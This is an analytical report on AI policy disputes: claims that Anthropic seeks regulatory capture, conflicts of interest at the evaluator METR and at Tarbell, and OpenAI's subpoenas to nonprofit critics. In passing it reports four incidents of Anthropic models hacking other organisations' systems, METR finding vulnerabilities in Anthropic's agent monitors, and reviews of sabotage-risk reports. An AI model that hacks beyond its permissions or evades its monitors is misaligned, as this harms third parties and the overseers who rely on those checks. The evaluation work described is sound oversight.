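The same reasoning applies to coalitions against regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018) applies Yandle's theory to deregulation and finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations. Opponents of AI regulation appeal to scientific progress, freedom for open-source developers and competition with China, and many people who believe these arguments have no money in AI.

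Andreessen has a financial interest in the debate himself. He calls developing AI a moral obligation to our children, and his venture capital firm, a16z, invests in companies that would benefit from lighter rules. In its "Little Tech Agenda", a16z argues that harmful government policies are the greatest threat to the start-ups behind America's technological leadership. Jacobs objects that Andreessen condemns other people's motives without examining his own, although he gets richer as AI succeeds. Andreessen may still be right about the threat to start-ups, since few companies with revenue of $20 million could survive a flat charge of $5 million a year.

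## Is Anthropic using safety rules to hold back its competitors?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar at the time, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

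Anthropic has mostly backed rules that spare small companies, so its record is little evidence that it wants to keep start-ups out. Some of its proposals would still help it compete against Chinese companies and against developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### The exchange of October 2025

Sacks was answering Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" the day before. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature". He wrote that Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool, and that he was "deeply afraid".

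The essay contains little policy. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and publish details about AI systems with the wrong goals. He did not ask for licences or limits on development. His line that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" helps Sacks's case, because it can sound like a plan to exploit a scare. But Clark went on to argue for having transparency rules in place before a crisis.

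Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks saying in May 2025 that mass unemployment and loss of control over AI were "legitimate things to worry about". But he thought Anthropic was exaggerating these risks and had an agenda.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and expressed its few disagreements in a "substantive, fact-forward way". He said the company had backed SB 53, California's AI transparency law, only because Congress had not acted. Clark compared such rules to labels on food and medicine, and said that simple ones, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He hoped they would prevent a restrictive reaction like the one that hit the nuclear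 industry.

Dario Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed the company's work for the government, including a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan. He said Anthropic had opposed just one proposed amendment to the president's tax and spending bill, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that it preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state ones. He denied that Anthropic's models were unusually biased. He argued that the real danger to American AI leadership was selling advanced chips to China, and said Anthropic was giving up significant revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies.

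Amodei answered that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". That's a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't cover those that train their own models and could compete with Anthropic.

### The record, bill by bill

| Proposal | Anthropic's position | Companies affected | Open-weight developers exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
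| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Sought a weaker bill, then leaned in favour | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | No |
| Ban on state AI laws (2025, rejected) | Opposed | Companies of every size, which would have escaped many state rules | Not applicable |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Supported | Mainly AI developers with revenue above $500 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the final version | Close to SB 53 | No |
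| Anthropic's federal framework (2026) | Wrote it | Developers of large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | No |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. It had no revenue threshold, so it could have covered a well-funded start-up. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators weakened it, chiefly by removing a planned state agency and the state's power to punish companies before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic's request to remove the agency makes it unlikely that the company hoped to use a friendly regulator to exclude rivals.

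In a post on X two years later, Amodei described Anthropic as "ambivalent" about SB 1047 and said it had objected to the bill's low threshold. That objection fits poorly with the transparency framework Anthropic proposed in 2025. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the framework would have applied to companies with annual revenue of about $100 million or spending of about $1 billion. A developer with revenue of $300 million would have had to comply with it but is exempt from the main duties of SB 53.

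SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, and it protects whistleblowers. Amodei exaggerates slightly when he says it completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. A smaller developer that trains a model above the law's computing threshold must still publish a shorter report and notify the state of serious incidents. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly before it passed.

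Anthropic also had little to lose from SB 53. It wrote that the law formalises practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow", so it added more work for large competitors that had disclosed less. That's some evidence that the law gave Anthropic a commercial advantage, but over companies such as Meta rather than start-ups.

Anthropic's opposition to the ban on state laws is the best example to support Sacks's complaint about start-ups. The ban's defeat preserved state AI laws in general, including any without the exemptions Anthropic favours. A small company that sells hiring software may care more about state rules on automated hiring than about SB 53. But the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1, so it would almost certainly have failed without Anthropic's opposition. Anthropic wasn't "principally responsible" for SB 53 either. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written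 SB 1047, introduced it in January 2025, and Anthropic endorsed it in September, days before it passed.

When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Clark said that Anthropic had no official position and worried that the bill could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53, including the $500 million threshold. Anthropic's *Policy* page now lists the act among the laws the company advocated, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

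Sacks's remark about state regulation is more accurate now than when he made it. In 2026 Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then endorsed a version of the bill with neither provision.

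### The federal framework of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published an Advanced AI Framework that went well beyond transparency. Developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. The framework offers several options for letting the government block dangerous models, and some of these options would require the government to go to court.

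These duties would apply only to a developer that trains models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich new company even if it had almost no sales. Such a company could soon compete with Anthropic, but a dangerous model would pose the same risk whether it came from a start-up or an established company.

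Many critics overlook these thresholds. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules, but hardly any company that small would meet both conditions. The burden on companies that have just crossed the thresholds is a more serious concern. A flat cost of $5 million a year would be 1% of such a company's revenue but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026.

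Fernandez told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". But Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, so a successful young competitor could reach $500 million quickly.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the subtler argument that Amodei proposed audits in his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development but did not mention product liability. Audits are a fixed cost, whereas liability grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. This is a fair criticism of the essay, but it is weakened by the June framework, in which Anthropic asked for penalties that rise with global revenue and wrote that compliance should not give a company immunity from existing liability law.

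Anthropic also wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the framework. That would leave Anthropic open to regulation by many states. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's federal proposal, published eight days earlier, gave far more detail on how to override state law than on how to measure danger or qualify assessors.

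### Open weights and Chinese rivals

None of these proposals singles out open-weight models, but developers of such models would probably find a safety test harder to pass. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that guardrails are very difficult to apply to these models and that nobody can withdraw the models after release. The framework would judge a model's risk with its safeguards in place, so an evaluator might approve a closed model and reject an open one with the same abilities. That could be the right decision for public safety, and it would also send customers to companies that sell closed models, such as Anthropic.

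Amodei wrote the post because of a dispute over Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as American models at a fraction of the cost. US officials were considering restrictions, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised a letter opposing them. Google and OpenAI held back at first but later signed; Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Sacks and others accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

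Amodei answered that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He admitted that banning Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and mandatory testing of capable models, whether open or closed.

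The chip controls and the action on distillation are meant to hold back Chinese developers, and Amodei says so. His stated reason is that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for military superiority or repression. Whatever his reason, Anthropic would gain commercially from both policies. It would gain more from a crackdown on distillation if, as some advocates of open models fear, the crackdown also restricted models whose developers never copied anyone.

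### The "DMV for AI"

The argument resumed in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker repeated a story from people he trusted. Amodei had supposedly said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself, but the remark is second-hand and has no named witness, so it is poor evidence either way.

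On 15 August Amodei wrote on X that treating all regulation as capture was too simple, because the effects of regulation depend on what the rules contain. He said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage. For example, the government tests it favoured were stricter for the most powerful models. He argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because models improve with the resources that go into them. He also supported an idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a body like FINRA, which is funded by American brokerage firms and polices them under federal oversight.

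Sacks thought calling such a body self-regulating was "a total fig leaf" for a new government agency. He compared it to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said models would wait for approval while China moved ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) also reports Sacks's argument that rich industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

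Sacks was right that Amodei now wanted compulsory testing before release, which could produce a queue. But Anthropic's earlier public positions suggest he was wrong that Amodei had "always wanted" this. The company argued against a new state regulator in 2024 and asked mainly for transparency in 2025. A queue for only the most powerful models would also delay Anthropic while weaker competitors caught up. It could later become a barrier, though, for a start-up that reached the frontier with only one product to sell and had to wait months to release it.

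Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Restaurants aren't a close comparison, since opening one doesn't take billions of dollars. His other example, the car industry, is closer, and it is fairly concentrated, though he argues that regulation is not the main reason.

### What Anthropic stands to gain and lose

Anthropic has a motive to limit competition. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". A reputation for safety may also win it cautious customers such as banks and hospitals. But a law that held every large developer to the same standard would reduce that advantage, because the reputation is worth most when rivals do less.

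The company's warnings have also hurt it. On 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei published an essay to accompany the framework, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The administration cited a way around Fable's safeguards, which thezvi, in *AI #173*, dismissed as little more than asking the model to fix faulty code. Critics said Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI.

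The restriction was temporary, and Anthropic's annual revenue rate still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August. In July, just after seeing how a government could use power over its models, Anthropic again asked for mandatory testing. Sincere concern would explain the request, but so would a preference for predictable rules, with a right of appeal, over sudden orders.

Anthropic had clashed with the Defense Department earlier in the year. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) attributes the department's supply-chain designation of Anthropic to the company's limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic evidently risked government business to keep those limits. But the limits apply to its own products, so the episode is weak evidence about why it wants rules for everyone else.

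Anthropic's largest rivals have since moved closer to its position. By July 2026, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI had joined Amodei in calling for outside testing and for bodies that could limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis and Altman would be unlikely to do so if they thought such rules mainly helped Anthropic. But all three companies already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, so they could all benefit from a rule that kept other companies out.

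### Telling intent from side effect

Anthropic may intend to exclude rivals, its proposals may favour large companies as a side effect, or neither may be true. Public statements can't prove intent, because a company with bad motives would still talk about safety. Internal messages could, if they showed staff choosing a provision because it would hurt a competitor. So could private lobbying that contradicted Anthropic's public positions, such as asking legislators to lower a threshold it had praised. Sacks and the other critics have not produced either kind of evidence, and Anthropic's requests to weaken SB 1047 are evidence against such intent. Amodei does, however, openly want to slow down Chinese developers.

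Safety rules could hold back Anthropic's competitors even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere, and detecting this would require data on costs and behaviour. Researchers could check whether companies limit their growth to stay below $500 million in revenue, whether new developers give up training large models, and whether customers leave open-weight models after testing begins. If the covered companies' costs proved small and none of these things happened, the rules would not be meaningfully protecting Anthropic. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, so there has been little time to measure these effects.

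Anthropic could also make its motives easier to judge by supporting terms that remove its advantage. Its framework mentions a common industry fund as one way to pay evaluators. If companies paid 0.01% of their annual revenue into the fund, Anthropic would owe $6.5 million a year and a company with revenue of $500 million would owe $50,000.

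## Can evaluators and journalists paid by safety funders be independent?

Evaluators and journalists can be free of a donor's instructions and still have conflicts of interest. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI systems, has personal ties to Anthropic that might disqualify a financial auditor. There is much less evidence that METR's funding depends on the value of Anthropic's shares, the accusation that drew attention to the group in September 2026.

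### Kevin Bass's accusation

In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same access employees have, and named METR as an example. On 14 September, Kevin Bass, a Substack author who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos published *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which described his claims without checking them.

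Bass says that Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, that they now make up most of its portfolio, and that Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of METR's whole circle. In his account, METR's backers have more to give when Anthropic's value rises, and many of them would fail if Anthropic did, so METR cannot harm the company without endangering its own funding. He says the same money pays for alarming journalism through the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that funds reporters who cover AI, and that the alarm creates demand for evaluators. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and that Congress should investigate.

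### Where the Anthropic shares are

Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and in early 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit. According to Protos, Forbes estimated in November 2025 that the stake was worth $500 million, and later wrote that it could be as much as 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is 0.8% of that, so he treats Forbes's upper limit as the actual size of the stake. The fifteenfold increase he describes is also unreliable, because it compares an estimate with an upper limit.

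The public doesn't know which nonprofit holds the shares. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times article in which the couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name it. Moskovitz has said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which suggests that Good Ventures holds them. But the foundation's latest available tax return doesn't list Anthropic, because it groups private investments into broad categories. Alexander Berger replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle much, since Coefficient advises Good Ventures on its grants.

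If Good Ventures does hold the shares, they are probably less than half of its portfolio. Its tax return reports $10.1 billion in assets, and adding the full $7.7 billion would bring the total to $17.8 billion, with 43% in Anthropic. Even 43% would give the foundation a serious financial interest in the company, and a further rise in Anthropic's price could push the share past half. But if the shares became worthless, Good Ventures would still have about $10 billion, so its grantees would not have to close.

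### Who pays METR

The step from Good Ventures to METR has the least evidence. METR lists more than a dozen funding sources, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute, pooled funds run by Longview, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient, but it gives no amounts and ends with "many others", so it doesn't rule out a gift from either. Open Philanthropy did fund METR's former parent body, the Alignment Research Center, when METR was still called ARC Evals. Some of Moskovitz's money could also reach METR through a pooled fund.

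METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative that pools many donors' money. This was METR's share of $38 million for a joint project with RAND.

Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is a clearer link, although Bass's post doesn't mention him. METR acknowledges receiving money that his SFF recommended, so at least one of its funders has owned a stake in a company it evaluates.

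METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Featured Research* adds that it takes no compensation for assessing their risks. Its *Why donate?* also rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". METR's founder, Beth Barnes, earlier wrote on the effective altruism forum (as elizabethbarnes) that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

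Anthropic, like OpenAI and other companies, gives METR free use of its models, which would otherwise be a large expense. This is the only part of the "payroll" claim with clear support.

### How $71 million became $142 million

METR's *Updates* page reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Protos described this as "annualized funding commitments of $142M", which is twice that amount. The doubled figure is what donors would promise in a year at the same pace, not what METR would receive in a year. If the $71 million covers three years, like Coefficient's $68 million promise to Epoch AI, METR will receive about $24 million a year from it, a sixth of $142 million.

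Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. This is almost exactly a third of the $68 million promised and presumably the first year's payment. Annualising the full $68 million as if Epoch had raised it in six months would give $136 million.

### How much could METR lose?

If Bass is right about every link, a harsh review from METR that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would cost the foundation $77 million on paper. If METR could otherwise have expected to receive 1% of that money, the review would cost it $770,000, probably spread over many years. That is a small sum for METR, which has just raised $71 million and would lose far more if donors stopped trusting its reviews. The incentive would matter more if a review could ruin Anthropic, but none of METR's criticisms has done that so far.

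Moskovitz replies that he and Tuna get "no personal benefit" from the shares. This answers the charge that he is enriching himself, but not Bass's point that a richer foundation has more money to spend on its causes. His public statements are better evidence in his favour. The week Anthropic went public, he told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." Someone who mainly wanted to protect the share price would be unlikely to say that.

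### Conflicts that need no instruction

METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is a greater concern than its possible dependence on Anthropic's shares. METR needs the company's permission to test a model before release, and a company that dislikes a review can refuse next time. Barnes herself gave free model access as an example of METR's "conflicting incentives". Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

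The evaluators and the people they evaluate often know each other. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally count as conflicted. Careers create a similar problem, because METR hires researchers who might otherwise work for AI companies, and an evaluator may one day want a job at the company she is reviewing.

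People connected to METR have also had personal ties to Anthropic. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page, written while he was still at Open Philanthropy, described him as an unpaid adviser and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest. He now works at Anthropic. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) adds that Paul Christiano, who led METR's parent body, once shared a house with Amodei. These ties are good reasons for caution. The article also criticizes METR because several of its staff came from Oxford and Barnes was close to effective altruism as a student, but those backgrounds are weak evidence of how they would judge an Anthropic model.

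Funders have similar ties. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict of interest policy that many of its staff are involved in, or personally close to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants.

METR also attracts people who already worry about AI. Its mission statement warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and someone who found that idea absurd would be unlikely to apply. This should make METR more likely to exaggerate the danger of Anthropic's models, whereas Bass expects it to play the danger down. The same evaluator could have both biases, overestimating the risk from AI in general while trusting Anthropic too much because her friends work there.

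### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's record with Anthropic is mixed, though it should be gentle if these ties determined its conclusions. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and imprecise questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

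Two months earlier, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also published favourable judgements. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. In October, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of a newer risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

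Nearly all of the critical findings came out before Bass's post, so METR did not produce them to answer him. But a sceptic could fairly reply that METR criticises Anthropic's reasoning more readily than its conclusions, and that a company can tolerate such criticism. A better test would be to give the same evidence to evaluators without ties to Anthropic and compare the results. The eight-week investigation that METR and Anthropic announced in September is also a harder test than reviewing a report, because it concerns four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked into other organisations' systems.

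METR works on similar terms for OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and in October it reported on weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI would be unlikely to let METR inspect its internal systems if it believed Anthropic controlled METR.

A colleague from Redwood Research took part in the October work. Redwood's funding is easier to trace than METR's, because Stan reports that it runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Bass's theory predicts the opposite bias when Redwood investigates OpenAI, since a funder with Anthropic shares could profit from a report that damaged Anthropic's competitor. OpenAI had nonetheless brought Redwood in to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

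### The Tarbell Center

In Coefficient's public archive, Protos found two grants totalling $3.7 million to Tarbell, an AI journalism organisation. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says that donors have no control over its reporting.

Bass writes that Tarbell "publishes" alarming articles in The Verge, Science, Time and other outlets, but the outlets' own editors decide what to print. Tarbell influences coverage earlier, when it chooses which reporters to support. A newsroom that gets an AI reporter at little or no cost will probably run more stories about AI, just as a senator's office with a Horizon fellow can do more work on AI policy.

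An editorial firewall can stop a donor from ordering or blocking a story. But other subjects can still go uncovered because no donor paid for a reporter, and a reporter can still guess what would help her get another fellowship. AI companies and investors can therefore reasonably complain if an article about them doesn't mention that a safety funder helped pay its author, even if every fact in it is correct.

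Tarbell's publication, Transformer, discloses Coefficient's funding and has criticised Public First Action, which Anthropic supports, for hiding its donors. A publication that existed to promote Anthropic would have avoided the subject. A researcher could look for subtler bias by comparing articles by Tarbell's fellows with articles on the same events by colleagues whom Tarbell doesn't pay.

### Possible remedies

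The easiest remedy is for METR to publish how much each donor gives. Epoch already does this for donations of $70,000 or more, so readers can see how much it depends on Coefficient. The same information about METR would confirm or refute most of Bass's claim. Moskovitz and Tuna could also name the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares, or have it sell them now that the company is public.

Pooled funding makes it harder for one donor to threaten an evaluator, but it can also hide where the money came from. That problem will grow as Anthropic's founders and employees give away their fortunes. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts that it will handle much of the new giving. METR's rule would stop an Anthropic founder from giving METR $10 million directly, but it might not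 stop her from giving the same money to Coefficient, which could then independently decide to fund METR.

METR could bar staff from work on companies where they have close friends or relatives. Recusal works for individual conflicts of interest, but the field is small, and Gyges suspects that METR as a whole would have to stop evaluating Anthropic if it followed auditors' rules.

Another evaluator, Apollo Research, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that building a healthy evaluation industry includes paying evaluators fairly for their work, as more established industries do. If companies paid evaluators, the evaluators would depend less on philanthropists but would have a reason to please the companies. A regulator could limit this incentive by collecting the fees itself and assigning an evaluator to each company.

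Government evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute don't need donors, and a law could give them access that a company couldn't withdraw. The institute has, however, given money to METR. Governments also have their own interests. An American agency that evaluated Anthropic would answer to an administration that has clashed with the company over military use of Claude, so it would also need legal protection from political pressure.

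## What did OpenAI's subpoenas to its nonprofit critics demand, and what came of them?

Bass and most of the other critics who trace safety money work from tax returns and published grant lists. OpenAI could use subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. In the summer and autumn of 2025, its lawyers served them on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. The lawyers demanded private messages about OpenAI, in many cases a full list of funders, and from two of the groups everything they had on certain California bills. OpenAI wanted to know whether Elon Musk was secretly behind its critics. No evidence that he paid for their criticism has become public, although one of the seven, FLI, took money from him years earlier.

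### Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's countersuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of putting commercial gain above the public good. Later that year the public learned that OpenAI might turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public mission as well as its shareholders. Like Musk, many charities and AI safety groups opposed this. They had their own reasons, fearing that OpenAI's nonprofit would lose control of the company and of assets that belonged to the public.

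OpenAI (2025) countersued in April, accusing Musk of a "campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation" meant to clear the way for his own AI company, xAI. Its examples included his lawsuits and his $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which it called a sham. It also complained that Musk had quietly set up xAI in March 2023 and, only days later, supported a six-month pause on models more advanced than GPT-4, which would have let xAI catch up. FLI's open letter had called for that pause. If Musk had secretly paid other groups to attack OpenAI, the payments would have been evidence for the countersuit, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for them.

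### Who received the subpoenas

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identified seven organisations.

| Organisation | What it had done | Part in Musk's case |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Criticised the restructuring and supported SB 53, California's AI transparency law | Filed a brief |
| The Midas Project | Published a critical report on OpenAI and organised an open letter | None |
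| Ekō | Campaigned to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | None |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Took part in an open letter against the restructuring | None |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets | None known |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Opposed the restructuring | None known |
| FLI | Campaigned for limits on AI development | None known |

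Encode's filing was an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court on a legal question without becoming a party to the case. Law360's list of the case's documents shows that Delaware's attorney general filed one too. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, wrote that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed nothing. He added that he expected the attorney general to be subpoenaed soon.

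The lawyers also served some people individually, including Encode general counsel Nathan Calvin, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, and FLI president Max Tegmark.

### The nine requests to Calvin

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, posted the requests that the company had sent to Calvin. *OpenAI #15*, a post by thezvi that is very hostile to the company, reproduces them.

| Request | Documents demanded |
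|---|---|
| 1 | Anything on a role for Musk in founding Encode |
| 2 | Anything on coordination with Musk, FLI, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in advocacy about OpenAI or the lawsuit |
| 3 | All communications with them about OpenAI or the lawsuit |
| 4 | Anything on gifts, grants, loans or investments from Musk |
| 5 | Enough to identify all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates |
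| 6 | Everything on OpenAI's governance or structure |
| 7 | Everything on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI |
| 8 | Anything on Musk's involvement in an open letter to OpenAI |
| 9 | Everything on Musk's bid, or any other bid, for OpenAI |

OpenAI asked about Zuckerberg because Musk had reportedly tried to bring him into the bid. Requests 5, 6 and 7 weren't limited to Musk or Zuckerberg. Read literally, the seventh covered any text message in which Calvin discussed the wording of SB 53 with a legislator. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served Calvin and Encode in early August, when legislators were still considering the bill.

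OpenAI made different demands of other recipients. It asked Johnston for his funders, everything on OpenAI's governance and documents about investment in the company. It did not ask him about any bill. It reportedly asked LASST about SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and about AB 501, which might have blocked the restructuring. It asked the San Francisco Foundation about Musk, Meta and Zuckerberg, and demanded everything connected with OpenAI's structure. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told Field that the foundation had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk.

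### What happened to Johnston

Johnston was The Midas Project's only employee. On the evening of 19 August, his roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal papers. The man worked for Smoking Gun Investigations, an Oklahoma firm OpenAI had hired to deliver them. Johnston was in California, and he eventually received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for his organisation. The headline of Landymore's later article, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, makes this sound more menacing than it was.

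The demands were still serious for an organisation of that size. Johnston had gathered material for his report in confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and he held private information about people who had signed the open letter. He said that full compliance would have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. He would gladly have answered a question about Musk. He told Field that The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so if Musk was funding it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it." OpenAI could have checked the group's income in its public tax return.

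Lawyers told Johnston that the requests were unreasonable and that he didn't have to produce everything. He then tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer refused. At least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, though the others may have had different reasons. A one-person watchdog without insurance has to be more careful about what it publishes, even if it never hands over a document.

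Costs were less of a problem for Calvin because lawyers represented Encode for free, saving it thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. He kept quiet until Newsom signed SB 53 because he didn't want to distract from the bill. He later called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon argued that Encode had raised questions by quickly filing in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding. He found it odd that a safety group would side with Musk, and he wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He called the subpoena a routine step that accused nobody. He also said that the deputy who served Calvin at home had called ahead to arrange a time, and that deputies often serve papers as a part-time job.

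Page replied that Encode's brief included funding information. He and Kwon could both be right, since a group can say who paid for a brief without listing everyone who supports the group.

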